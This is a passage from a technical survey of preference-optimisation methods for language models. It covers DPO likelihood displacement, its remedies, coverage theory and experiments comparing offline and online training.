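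A model can improve even as the chosen response becomes less probable. *AIPO* (2024) reports a variant of DPO that improved performance although the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. Some reports of displacement also describe a weaker effect. In the vision-language experiments of *ACPO* (2026), the chosen response's implied reward rose early in standard DPO training, then fell to about +2, while the rejected response's fell to −25. A positive implied reward means the chosen response is still more probable than under the reference model. If training began from that model, this result is not displacement by the definition of Razin and colleagues, which compares the end of training with the start.

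The damage depends on which responses gain the lost probability. A chat prompt has many good answers, so the probability may move to another good one. In mathematics few responses are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers in which DPO tended to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning. Even in mathematics, one correct derivation can lose probability to another. A developer with a verifier can check whether the probability is moving to other correct responses by sampling from the policy during training and tracking the pass rate alongside the log-probability of the chosen responses.

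### Malformed text and near misses

The two mechanisms suggest different risks at different rejection stages. Early checks catch malformed text, to which the policy may already assign low probability. Squeezing should be strongest when training lowers that probability further, and DPO's own weight gives little protection because it starts at the same value for every pair. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of vision-language models, reports the squeezing effect for such "easy negatives", for which the weight often does not shrink enough.

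How far this applies to a filter log depends on which model generated the samples. A policy rarely samples very improbable tokens, so its own broken outputs consist mostly of likely tokens, perhaps after one unlikely token that caused the error. Rejected samples from other models, like those in CRAFT, can contain many more tokens that are improbable under the policy. Long training can also make any rejected token improbable, whatever its initial probability.

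In code experiments by Cai and colleagues, rejected programs to which the reference model assigned low probability gave slightly better results than likely ones, and even meaningless text did no visible harm. These results count against a simple rule. But the experiments measured success on problems, and adding probability to the tokens that were already most likely may do little damage if those tokens are usually right.

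Looping text is malformed, but the policy gives the later part of a loop high probability because, as *DharmaOCR* explains, each repetition makes the next one more likely. In the three-response arithmetic, lowering the probability of a likely output is the safer case. Training with loops as rejected responses cut the rate of degenerate outputs by up to 87.6% in relative terms, while transcription quality held steady or improved. Loops run until they hit the length limit, so the two responses in each pair have very different lengths.

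Near misses carry the risk from similarity. In the divisor problem, the accepted answer and the one that ended on 6 could open with the same words. Where both the tokens and their contexts are identical, the upward and downward pushes cancel. At the first token that differs, training raises the probability of the accepted token and lowers that of the rejected one. After that, the two answers may keep using the same words in slightly different contexts. Training then makes those words more likely in one context and less likely in another that the network represents almost identically.

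By that argument, shared openings should be safe and shared wording after the error should be risky. This would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that near misses worked better when the two responses shared an opening, but they didn't measure the probabilities in that experiment. Edit distance failed as a predictor, which is also a reason not to judge pairs by their wording alone.

The refusal experiment is most relevant to pairs of two failures. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs with two answers of the same type. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two compliant answers. An accepted answer paired with a discarded one resembles the mixed pairs, while the extra pairs that come from ranking failures by stage resemble the same-type pairs, which is a further reason to give those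 extra pairs little weight.

### Adding a likelihood term

The most common remedy adds ordinary training on the chosen response. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen response in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and a chosen response of 200 tokens, the added upward push is 0.005, a tenth of the initial DPO push. The DPO push shrinks as the gap widens and the added one does not, so it matters more later in training, when displacement tends to appear.

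On GSM8K, the chosen responses lost probability under plain DPO, especially when the model had first been fine-tuned on them. With the added term, they gained probability while the rejected responses lost it. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised the probability of both, so training against the rejected ones was still useful. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6% over several rounds, but each round also used new samples, so the added term accounts for only part of the gain. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO with this term also outperformed plain DPO in its setting.

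In the refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term stopped the refusal rate from dropping. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised it by more. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also worked, but the refusal rate fell again with larger shares. A developer who has few accepted samples may not be able to discard 85% of the pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues against such filtering and proposes MixDPO, which keeps difficult pairs and uses a curriculum to control when the model trains on them. MixDPO outperformed DPO with a likelihood term when Llama-3-8B was trained on UltraFeedback, but UltraFeedback is a chat dataset, so the comparison doesn't show which method works better with verifier labels.

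Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began pushing their probability down. Judged by ChatGPT, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against the standard pipeline before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 47% and 60%. The method assumes that rejected responses are only slightly worse than chosen ones. If the rejected responses had failed a correctness check, a developer would be teaching the policy wrong answers and relying on DPO to undo that.

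### Adjusting for length and choosing pairs

The DPO gradient adds up the pushes on all tokens, so a rejected loop of 2,000 tokens can dominate a chosen answer of 200. *SimPO* (2024) divides each log-probability by the response's length and drops the reference model. Its pair weight is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\gamma\right),$$

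where $\gamma$ is a target margin. Dropping the reference model has a useful effect on malformed text. Suppose $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ and the chosen response has an average log-probability of −0.3 per token. A near miss at −0.35 gets a weight of 0.71, and malformed text at −3 gets 0.01. DPO would start both at 0.5. But *SimPO* still rewards only a gap, so both responses can lose probability.

Weights can also differ within a response. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) multiplies each token's gradient by its own weight. This could concentrate training on the step that makes a near miss wrong, if the tokens in that step get larger weights.

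Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, go further and leave some pairs out altogether. Their method, SAGE, rescores pairs during training and updates only on the most useful ones. It measures usefulness as the squared gradient of the loss divided by the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes. If $p=\sigma(u)$ is the policy's current confidence in the right order, the gradient has size $1-p$ and the curvature is $p(1-p)$. On 4,134 pairs of mathematical solutions, the rankings at steps 50 and 250 had a correlation below 0.5, so a selection made before training soon goes out of date. Pairs that SAGE would discount caused sudden jumps in the gradient in 21% of the steps that used them, compared with 5% for pairs it kept.

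For a single gap, however, the ratio simplifies to $(1-p)/p$, which ranks pairs in the same order as DPO's own weight. The full score can rank them differently only because it adds separate terms for the two responses and divides by their length. It also favours pairs that the policy gets confidently wrong, and mislabelled pairs tend to be among these. Wu and colleagues trained with a loss that, unlike DPO's, scores each response separately, so their accuracy gains do not show how much SAGE would reduce displacement under DPO.

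### Limiting the downward push

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces the problem to the rejected term in the DPO loss. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows without limit, whatever happens to the chosen one. The rejected term can therefore dominate training and move probability to responses outside the dataset. Several losses limit how strongly training pushes down the rejected response's probability.

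Negative preference optimization (NPO), which researchers developed in 2024 to make models forget particular data, keeps only the rejected half of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Minimising a response's log-probability is the simplest way to suppress it, but this loss has no lower limit and its push never weakens. The NPO loss cannot go below zero, and its push has strength $2\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l))$, which starts at 1 and fades as the response becomes less probable, as slowly as DPO's weight does. The first NPO step is identical to the one-sided step in the three-response table, which lowers the probability of the correct response from 0.100 to 0.052. A bounded penalty limits how much damage accumulates, but it does not determine where the probability goes.

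*ACPO* keeps both halves of the pair but constrains the rejected side, and the chosen response's implied reward stayed steadier than under DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty that ties the policy to the reference model. Such penalties average a function $f(t)$ of the ratio $t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the paper proves that resisting displacement requires $f$ to have its lowest point at $t=1$ or above. The KL penalty behind DPO fails this condition because it uses $f(t)=t\log t$, whose lowest point is at $1/e$, about 0.37. SquaredPO, a loss designed to meet the condition, reduced displacement and stayed competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks. Most of those tests used one model and one dataset, and the proof does not establish that meeting the condition is enough to resist displacement.

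## Why does fixed training data stop matching the model?

The remedies for likelihood displacement act on the responses in the training pairs, but probability can also move to responses outside those pairs. As the policy changes, a fixed dataset contains less and less of what the policy generates.

### Another model's data, old data and filtered data

Preference pairs can fail to match the policy because another model or an older version of the policy wrote the responses, or because filtering changed which responses remain. One dataset can have all three problems.

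Training on responses from another model, such as CRAFT's discarded solutions, does not always hurt. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) trained Llama and Mistral models with four offline losses, using either a dataset's existing responses or new ones sampled from the model before training. On Magpie-Air, whose responses come from a stronger model, most methods did best with the existing responses. On UltraFeedback, whose responses were worse than the models' own, most did best with the models' samples. The better choice also depended on the KL penalty. With the paper's own method, a model's own samples worked better at $\beta=0.1$, but the best result came from the stronger model's responses at $\beta=0.003$, which lets the policy move much further.

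Responses from an older policy match the policy being trained at the first update, but become outdated as it changes. Once the policy reliably adds one to each exponent in the divisor problem, the answer that ended on 6 contains an error the policy no longer makes. Xu and colleagues adapt the KL penalty to this drift by using the version of the policy that generated the current data as the reference model.

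Filtering creates a mismatch between the training data and the model even if the current policy generated every sample. Only one in eight answers to the divisor question is correct, but half the responses in the resulting pairs are correct. The pairs also underrepresent very easy and very hard prompts, because their samples often all pass or all fail.

There is little direct evidence on how this selection affects training. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) studied a different kind of selection in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They taught a small model to imitate human preference labels and used it to label pairs for a larger one. Training the larger model on the 30% of pairs with the most confident labels worked better than training on all of them or using human labels. Confident labels are probably also more accurate, so the improvement could come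 from cleaner labels, a different mix of pairs, or both.

### Two policies with the same loss

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a chosen one, a rejected one, and one that nobody has sampled or checked. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | KL divergence from the reference |
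|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.585 | 0.57 |
| Policy B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.585 | 1.15 |

Policies A and B have the same loss because the difference is the same:

$$\log\frac{0.90}{0.40}-\log\frac{0.09}{0.40}=\log\frac{0.10}{0.40}-\log\frac{0.01}{0.40}=\log 10.$$

Every policy that makes the chosen response ten times as probable as the rejected one has the same loss, whether it gives an unseen response a probability of zero or nearly one.

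Which policy is better depends on whether the unseen response is correct, and the data do not include that information. If the response is wrong, policy A passes the verifier 90% of the time and policy B 10%. If it is correct, A passes 91% of the time and B 99%. An online method running policy B would sample the unseen response on almost nine attempts in ten, and the verifier would check it. A KL penalty computed on fresh samples would also distinguish the policies, even without the verifier, because B is twice as far from the reference model as A.

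The loss alone does not determine which of these policies training reaches. With independent logits, gradient descent would reach about (0.79, 0.08, 0.13), and it can reach policy B only if the logits share parameters.

A loss with an absolute target for each response can tell the two policies apart. Under the best policy, a response's log ratio is $r/\beta-\log Z$, and the obstacle to using this target is the sum $Z$ over all possible texts. Matrenok and colleagues point out that $Z$ depends only on how the reference model's rewards are distributed. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the reference model passes with probability $q$, then

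$$Z=1-q+q\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

If the unseen response in the example is wrong, $q$ is 0.40, and the target at $\beta=0.1$ is to make the chosen response 2.5 times as probable. It becomes 2.25 times as probable under policy A but only a quarter as probable under policy B. A filter log with eight samples per prompt gives a rough estimate of $q$.

Matrenok and colleagues tested a method that rewards a response by the share of reference samples it equals or beats, which makes $Z$ easy to calculate. After offline training on programming problems, their model had an average pass rate of 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. The gain may come partly from using the share of tests passed, which DPO reduces to a preference between two responses.

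### Coverage

Coverage theory asks how much a dataset can leave out before a method loses its guarantees. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over all prompts and responses. A large value means that the policy $\pi$ often gives a response that the reference model rarely does. Their analysis assumes that:

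- the reference model wrote the responses in the pairs;
- preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a true reward of limited size;
- the learned reward, which for DPO is the implied reward, has a small mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference model.

Global coverage requires the ratio to stay below a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for every possible policy. Some policies put all their probability on one response, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. In the three-response example, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is 5. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different 100-token texts, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least that large.

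Local coverage requires the ratio to stay below a constant $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Let $J$ be the usual objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty. Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),$$

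where $\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ comes from online training with a learned reward model. The result for online training needs one more assumption, that the learned reward never exceeds some size $R'$. The trained policy's KL divergence then cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$. This limit holds because online training computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so moving probability to an unseen response adds to the penalty.

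Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee, even when its implied reward is accurate on the data. In the proof, the reference model can produce only two of the three possible responses. If DPO's implied reward for each of those two is too low by a small amount $\delta$, each gets only $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ times its optimal probability, and the third response gets the remaining $1-e^{-\delta/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.01 gives the third response almost 10% of the probability, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%. The KL penalty is then infinite, because the reference model never produces that response.

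The proof describes a worst case. It shows that such a policy is consistent with the data, but not that training will find it. A language model also gives every text some probability, so in practice the penalty is large rather than infinite. The constant for online methods can itself grow exponentially with the permitted KL divergence.

Song and colleagues tested the explanation by adding a KL penalty to DPO and computing it on fresh samples. On a summarisation task, the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and its KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. The fresh samples had no quality labels, so the gain must come from limiting drift. The model still did worse than models trained with PPO in earlier work, and the team concludes that coverage may not explain the whole gap.

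Probability that moves to unseen responses is not always misplaced. Suppose three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and each logit is a weighted sum of the features. Pairs in which the second response beats the first raise the weight on the second feature and lower the weight on the first, which helps the unseen third response most. If the logits of the chosen and rejected responses move apart by 2, the three probabilities go from one third each to 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867. The chosen response has lost probability, but the change is an improvement if the third response is the best. (Song and colleagues use these features to make this point, but the reward weights printed in their example make the third response the worst, so they appear to be in the wrong order.)

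In their simulation with 100 such responses, both DPO and online training raised the probability of the best response, even though the preference pairs included only 50 of the other responses and not the best one. In another simulation, with 500 unrelated responses, DPO raised the average probability of the responses missing from its training pairs, regardless of their reward. Plain gradient steps on independent logits would lower that average, so the increase probably depends on the training setup.

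*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* adds an account of how coverage changes during training. It analyses policies whose logits are weighted sums of features, assumes that the best policy belongs to this class, and assumes exact Bradley–Terry labels. Let $C$ measure how poorly the initial policy covers the best one, and let $R$ limit the size of the weights. To estimate the weights to within an error of $\epsilon$, a learner that samples only from the initial policy needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case. Online DPO needs on the order of

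$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right).$$

With $R=7$, $C=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 100,000 pairs offline and about 5,000 online, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Both methods need a first batch large enough to make up for the initial policy's poor coverage. Online DPO then samples its next batch from an improved policy, which covers the target better. If a different model generated the offline dataset, $C$ depends on that model's coverage instead.

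These rates apply to noisy preferences, and a verifier's pass–fail results don't have that kind of noise. According to the paper, a learner with exact rewards in the same linear setting can recover the best policy from one sufficiently large batch. The twentyfold difference therefore can't be assumed to hold for pass–fail data.

### Five explanations for the gap

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) investigated the cause experimentally in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, so that only the source of the samples differed. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled four public datasets. Offline training used those labels directly, while online training used a smaller preference model trained on them. At equal KL divergence from the starting model,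 the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best results were higher on all four datasets.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle the pairs and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on one chat dataset, where the result came close to online training |
| The offline responses are too poor | Replace both responses with samples from the finished online policy | Win rates stayed low |
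| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy on the pairs with its win rate | The separate preference model was more accurate, but a policy's accuracy did not predict its win rate |
| A loss that contrasts two responses is at fault | Train only on the better response of each pair | The gap remained, except on the same chat dataset |
| The policy is too small | Repeat with 3 and 11 billion parameters instead of 0.77 billion | The gap narrowed slowly and did not close |

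The clearest evidence that the data's age matters comes from shuffling the saved pairs. Training the same starting model on them in their original order reproduces the online run, because the model receives the same batches. Shuffling changes only when the model sees each pair, yet on most datasets it removed most of the online advantage. Performance held steady with a little shuffling and fell sharply with more, so the pairs need only come from roughly the same stage of training as the current policy.

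Shuffling also moves weak early responses to the end of training, where they may do damage. Using only the finished policy's responses avoids that problem, but those responses are far from what the starting model writes. In further tests, offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Widening the quality gap between the two responses did not help on its own. Of the properties Tang and colleagues examined, closeness to the policy mattered most consistently.

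This seems to conflict with the finding by Matrenok and colleagues that a stronger model's responses can work best. The difference may arise because their search included fine-tuning on the chosen responses before preference training, which brings the policy closer to the data.

Offline policies learned to rank the fixed pairs with 60–70% accuracy, while online policies stayed at or below about 50% but wrote better responses. The separate preference model also became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the data that the preference model was trained on. Online training with a learned preference model therefore has its own mismatch between training data and policy, which contributes to overoptimisation.

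### When checking is easier than generating

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* starts with a reason to expect no gap between RLHF and DPO. The reward model in RLHF learns from the same preference pairs as DPO. Using it to score new samples adds no human judgements, and fitting it can only lose information from the pairs. The paper proves that RLHF and DPO have the same set of best policies if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards, both optimisations succeed completely, and the policy class contains the solutions an unrestricted search would find.

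The proof doesn't depend on coverage, but it is compatible with Song and colleagues' result, as policies A and B show. A reward model trained on the single pair can give the unseen response any score, and a high enough score leads online training to policy B as well. Song and colleagues restrict this by limiting the size of the learned reward.

In one paper's summarisation experiment, online DPO beat human-written summaries in 56.1% of comparisons and offline DPO in 49.7%, although both used the same loss and the same number of updates. Of the explanations tested, the one that the experiments did not rule out is a gap between generation and verification. A reward can be a simpler function than the policy that maximises it, much as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. Fitting a reward model first therefore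 narrows the search to policies that are best under some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

If this is right, the online advantage should disappear when generating a good output is no harder than checking one. In one test, the model had to write two-word summaries, and adding a round of online DPO after offline DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another, the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, so a perfect judge would need to know the reference and could copy it. The overlap score was 0.354 after offline DPO and 0.352 after the online round.

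Both results fit the prediction, but the tests also changed other things. A two-word response has few tokens, so small errors in token probabilities have less chance to accumulate, and online training may have had less to correct.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) agrees that a separate reward model judges better, but disputes the explanation more directly. Any policy can serve as a reward model through its implied reward, but it tends to judge new text worse than a reward model with a separate output for the score. The paper finds that the implied reward relies more on superficial cues from particular tokens, and it presents evidence against the idea that the cause is a gap between generation and verification.

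With a filter cascade, online and offline training no longer start from the same information, because the cascade's programmatic checks do not come from the preference pairs. The checker for the divisor problem already has the correct answer, 24, so its result on a new solution from the policy adds information that the old pairs did not contain. Tang and colleagues similarly consider an online advantage unsurprising when the true reward is available, and try to explain why it also appears with a learned reward.

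### How pairs from each filter stage age

As a policy improves, its errors change, but the errors in a filter log do not. CRAFT's counts illustrate how large the mismatch could become. Suppose a policy's samples initially fail at the same rates as CRAFT's candidates, and training then cuts execution failures from 42.1% of samples to 4% while the pass rates at the later gates stay the same. The log would still show execution failures at the original 42.1% rate.

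| First failed gate | Share of discards in the old log | Share of discards from the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| Completeness | 24.1% | 45.3% |
| Reasoning judge | 26.3% | 49.3% |

Eliminating every execution failure would raise the original policy's share of accepted samples from 15.1% to 26.1%. The new policy has already reached 25.0%, so eliminating its remaining execution failures would add only about one percentage point. But if each sample rejected from the original policy supplies one training pair, half of the pairs still concern execution, and DPO's weighting reduces their influence only slowly. GRPO trains on samples from the current policy, so its mix of errors changes as the policy does.

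The new policy may also make errors that are not in the log. Programs that once crashed now reach the later gates, where they can fail because of faults that the crash had hidden. The policy may also have learned a new way to avoid crashing, such as replacing missing figures with zeros, and the training pairs won't penalize this if the old policy never did it.

Prompts go out of date in the same way. A prompt that the old policy solved one time in a hundred probably has no pair in the log. If the policy now solves it one time in five, eight new samples would give at least one pair 83% of the time. The log also still holds many pairs for prompts that the policy now solves every time.

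*DHRCL* shows the mix of errors shifting towards later checks, and Wu and colleagues found that individual pairs become more or less useful during training. The shuffling experiment shows that timing can matter even when the data are the same. None of these studies grouped preference pairs by rejection stage and tracked their value over time, so the claim that pairs from early stages lose their value first is an inference. The 4% failure rate in the example is an assumption.

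However, a pair can be useful even if the policy would rarely write its rejected response. Cai and colleagues found that training on unlikely rejected programs worked slightly better than training on likely ones. An accepted program differs from a crashing one in ways besides the crash, and the policy may learn some of those differences from the pair. Old pairs may also keep the policy from repeating errors it had stopped making.

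One could test this directly by saving the policy at several points in training, then continuing from each point in separate runs that each use pairs from a single rejection stage. Running fresh samples from each saved policy through every check would show which errors it still makes. If the inference is correct, execution pairs should help the early versions and add little to the later ones, while judge pairs should stay useful for longer.

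## How does offline training compare with online reinforcement learning?

As the policy trains, its outputs become less like those in a fixed set of pairs, but this matters in practice only if it lowers the trained model's scores. Teams that trained the same starting model both ways report results ranging from a 30-point lead for online training to a slight lead for offline training. Much of this range comes from differences in what each team kept the same between the two methods.

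### What a fair comparison holds equal

Ideally, an offline run and an online run would differ only in when the model generates its samples, with the same starting model, prompts, verifier, number of samples, tuning effort and compute. Few published comparisons match all six.

A useful comparison also requires a starting model with room to improve. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares several methods on GSM8K, but its starting model already scored 94.0%. Offline DPO reached 94.2% and online GRPO 93.7%, so these scores barely distinguish the two methods. On AIME26, a much harder competition with only 30 problems, DPO solved four (13.3%) and GRPO solved six (20.0%).

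Offline and online training can learn from different prompts even when given the same list, because only an online run gains usable prompts as the policy improves. This difference is part of what the experiment measures, so researchers should not try to remove it.

In many chat experiments, only the online method labels answers with a separate preference model, so part of the apparent advantage of new samples can come from a better labeller. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, started both kinds of run from the same small Pythia models. Iterative DPO performed better, but the separate preference model was also more accurate at judging answers than the DPO policy's implied reward. When they used a preference model's probabilities as soft labels for offline training, the result was comparable to iterative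 DPO and took about 42% less training time. A filter pipeline avoids this problem if it labels old and new samples with the same checks.

Offline training and online reinforcement learning can compare different sets of answers even when they draw the same number of samples. Suppose each draws 192 answers to a prompt that the model solves one time in a hundred. An offline run draws them all at once, gets about two correct answers, and can pair each with any of the 190 failures. GRPO, an online method, might draw eight at a time over 24 visits, comparing a correct answer only with the other seven in its group. If the policy never improved, about 22 of those visits would contain no correct answer and provide no training signal. Online training has to make up for this by improving the policy between visits.

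Tuning can determine which method performs better. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a search over learning rates for the open Apertus models. Offline DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score by 3.7 points. Online DPO from the same checkpoint raised it by 4.4 points with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, but by only 3.3 points with $10^{-6}$, the rate chosen for offline training. Offline DPO would therefore have scored higher if both methods had used that rate. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses the same settings for models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and acknowledges that they may not suit every size.

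A compute comparison should count sampling, checking, training and discarded tuning runs. Matching compute generally leaves other quantities unequal, because GRPO updates on every sample in a group while DPO updates on only two. A study should at least report which quantity it matched.

### The same loss with old and new samples

Lanchantin and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of when samples are generated. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model. They also ran GRPO with new samples at every step. They trained one set of models on mathematics problems with an answer checker, and another on 1,000 real user requests from the WildChat dataset with a reward model scoring the answers.

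The table gives accuracy in percent for mathematics. The chat columns give the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder user requests. Each chat cell lists the result judged by GPT-4, then the one judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 / 21.3 | 32.0 / 27.8 |
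| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 / 38.3 | 39.4 / 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 / 59.4 | 61.1 / 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | – | 78.7 / 60.7 | 58.5 / 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 / 60.1 | 62.8 / 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 / 55.0 | 59.1 / 54.3 |

Offline DPO produced substantial gains, but they were much smaller than online DPO's. It gained 6.3 points on Math500, compared with 11.3 for online DPO, and 25.9 points on AlpacaEval with the first judge, compared with 55.8. Semi-online training closed nearly all of the gap.

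Switching from offline to online training made more difference than choosing between the DPO and GRPO losses. Running DPO online instead of offline added 5.0 points on Math500, while replacing online DPO with GRPO changed the score by only 0.6. On AlpacaEval with the first judge, the corresponding differences were 29.9 and 7.9 points. GRPO scored lower than online DPO there but higher on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, so neither loss was consistently better.

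The experiment did not include an offline GRPO run, so it provides little evidence about how much the loss matters when the data are fixed. The loss may matter more in that setting. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, offline GRPO lowered GSM8K accuracy from 94.0% to 87.3%, while offline DPO preserved it. But the DPO run used a tenth of GRPO's learning rate and about a fortieth as many training examples, which could explain the difference.

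Some of the gaps are more certain than others. The standard errors measure variation across 50 sets of sampled answers, not across repeated training runs. On the 1,980 NuminaMath test problems, online DPO's lead over offline DPO was about four times its standard error. On AMC23, each method's standard error, five to seven points, was larger than the lead. The size of the chat gap also depends on the judge. Semi-online DPO with $s=10$ beat offline DPO on Arena-Hard by 21.7 points with GPT-4 as the judge and by 4.8 with GPT-4o.

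In the mathematics runs, online and semi-online DPO also regularly updated the reference model, while offline DPO kept the original. Without these updates, online DPO was more likely to collapse into very short answers with lower rewards. This difference cannot fully explain the gap between offline and online training, because the gap was still large in the chat experiments, where every run kept the original reference model.

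It is less clear whether the chat runs used equal numbers of samples. With 32 prompts per step and 1,500 steps, each prompt came up about 48 times. An offline run that reused its first pair each time would have used far fewer distinct answers than an online one. Lanchantin and colleagues describe offline answers as generated beforehand, but they also measured the entropy of answers sampled during the offline run, so the starting model may have kept producing new answers. If it did, the gap comes from sampling answers from an older model rather than from repeated data.

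All the runs used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which keeps the comparison consistent but may not have been the best rate for each method. The GRPO baseline seems reasonably strong with respect to group size, because increasing the group from 4 to 8 answers raised Math500 accuracy from 55.7% to 58.1%, and increasing it to 12 brought no further gain.

Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one in the group was not substantially different from using one random pair. Adding the GRPO loss to this version did not help. The likelihood term that earlier work used against likelihood displacement did not help either, probably because the chosen answers kept most of their probability in these runs. One incorrect answer per prompt may be enough when samples are new, but the experiments did not test whether more would help offline training.

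Gains on one reward did not reliably carry over to the other. Online DPO on chat requests alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat requests and math problems gave 57.3% on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues ran this experiment only online, so offline training might harm performance on other tasks more or less than online training does.

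### Two comparisons with smaller or less stable gaps

Online DPO had a much smaller advantage in the Apertus experiments. Starting from the same 8B checkpoint, offline DPO raised the average on the development benchmarks from 51.4 to 54.0, and online DPO raised it to 54.6. On held-out benchmarks, offline DPO raised the score from 49.3 to 50.8, and online DPO raised it to 52.0.

The offline data were unusually good. For each prompt, 24 models with up to 675 billion parameters wrote answers, and a judge model picked the best and the worst. Many of the chosen answers therefore came from models much stronger than the one in training. These results suggest that better answers can partly make up for the data being older or off-policy, but they don't measure the effect of timing alone. A filter log generated by the policy itself would not include answers from stronger models.

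At 70 billion parameters, offline DPO averaged slightly higher than online DPO, at 56.1 against 55.5. Both runs started from a checkpoint already trained with reinforcement learning, whose answers were short, averaging 253 tokens. Offline DPO raised the average length to 501 tokens. Some of its lead may come from reversing the earlier shortening, since the final recipe in *Apertus 1.5* uses offline DPO to restore answer length before online training.

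Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared training methods within one codebase, using Qwen2.5 models and GSM8K problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of online GRPO raised accuracy from 31.2% to 58.0%. Offline DPO on the model's own answers reached 49.1%, while fine-tuning on reference solutions reached 54.4%. On the harder MATH benchmark, the same GRPO and DPO models scored 26.6% and 26.5%. Li attributes much of the GSM8K difference to whether the models follow the answer format.

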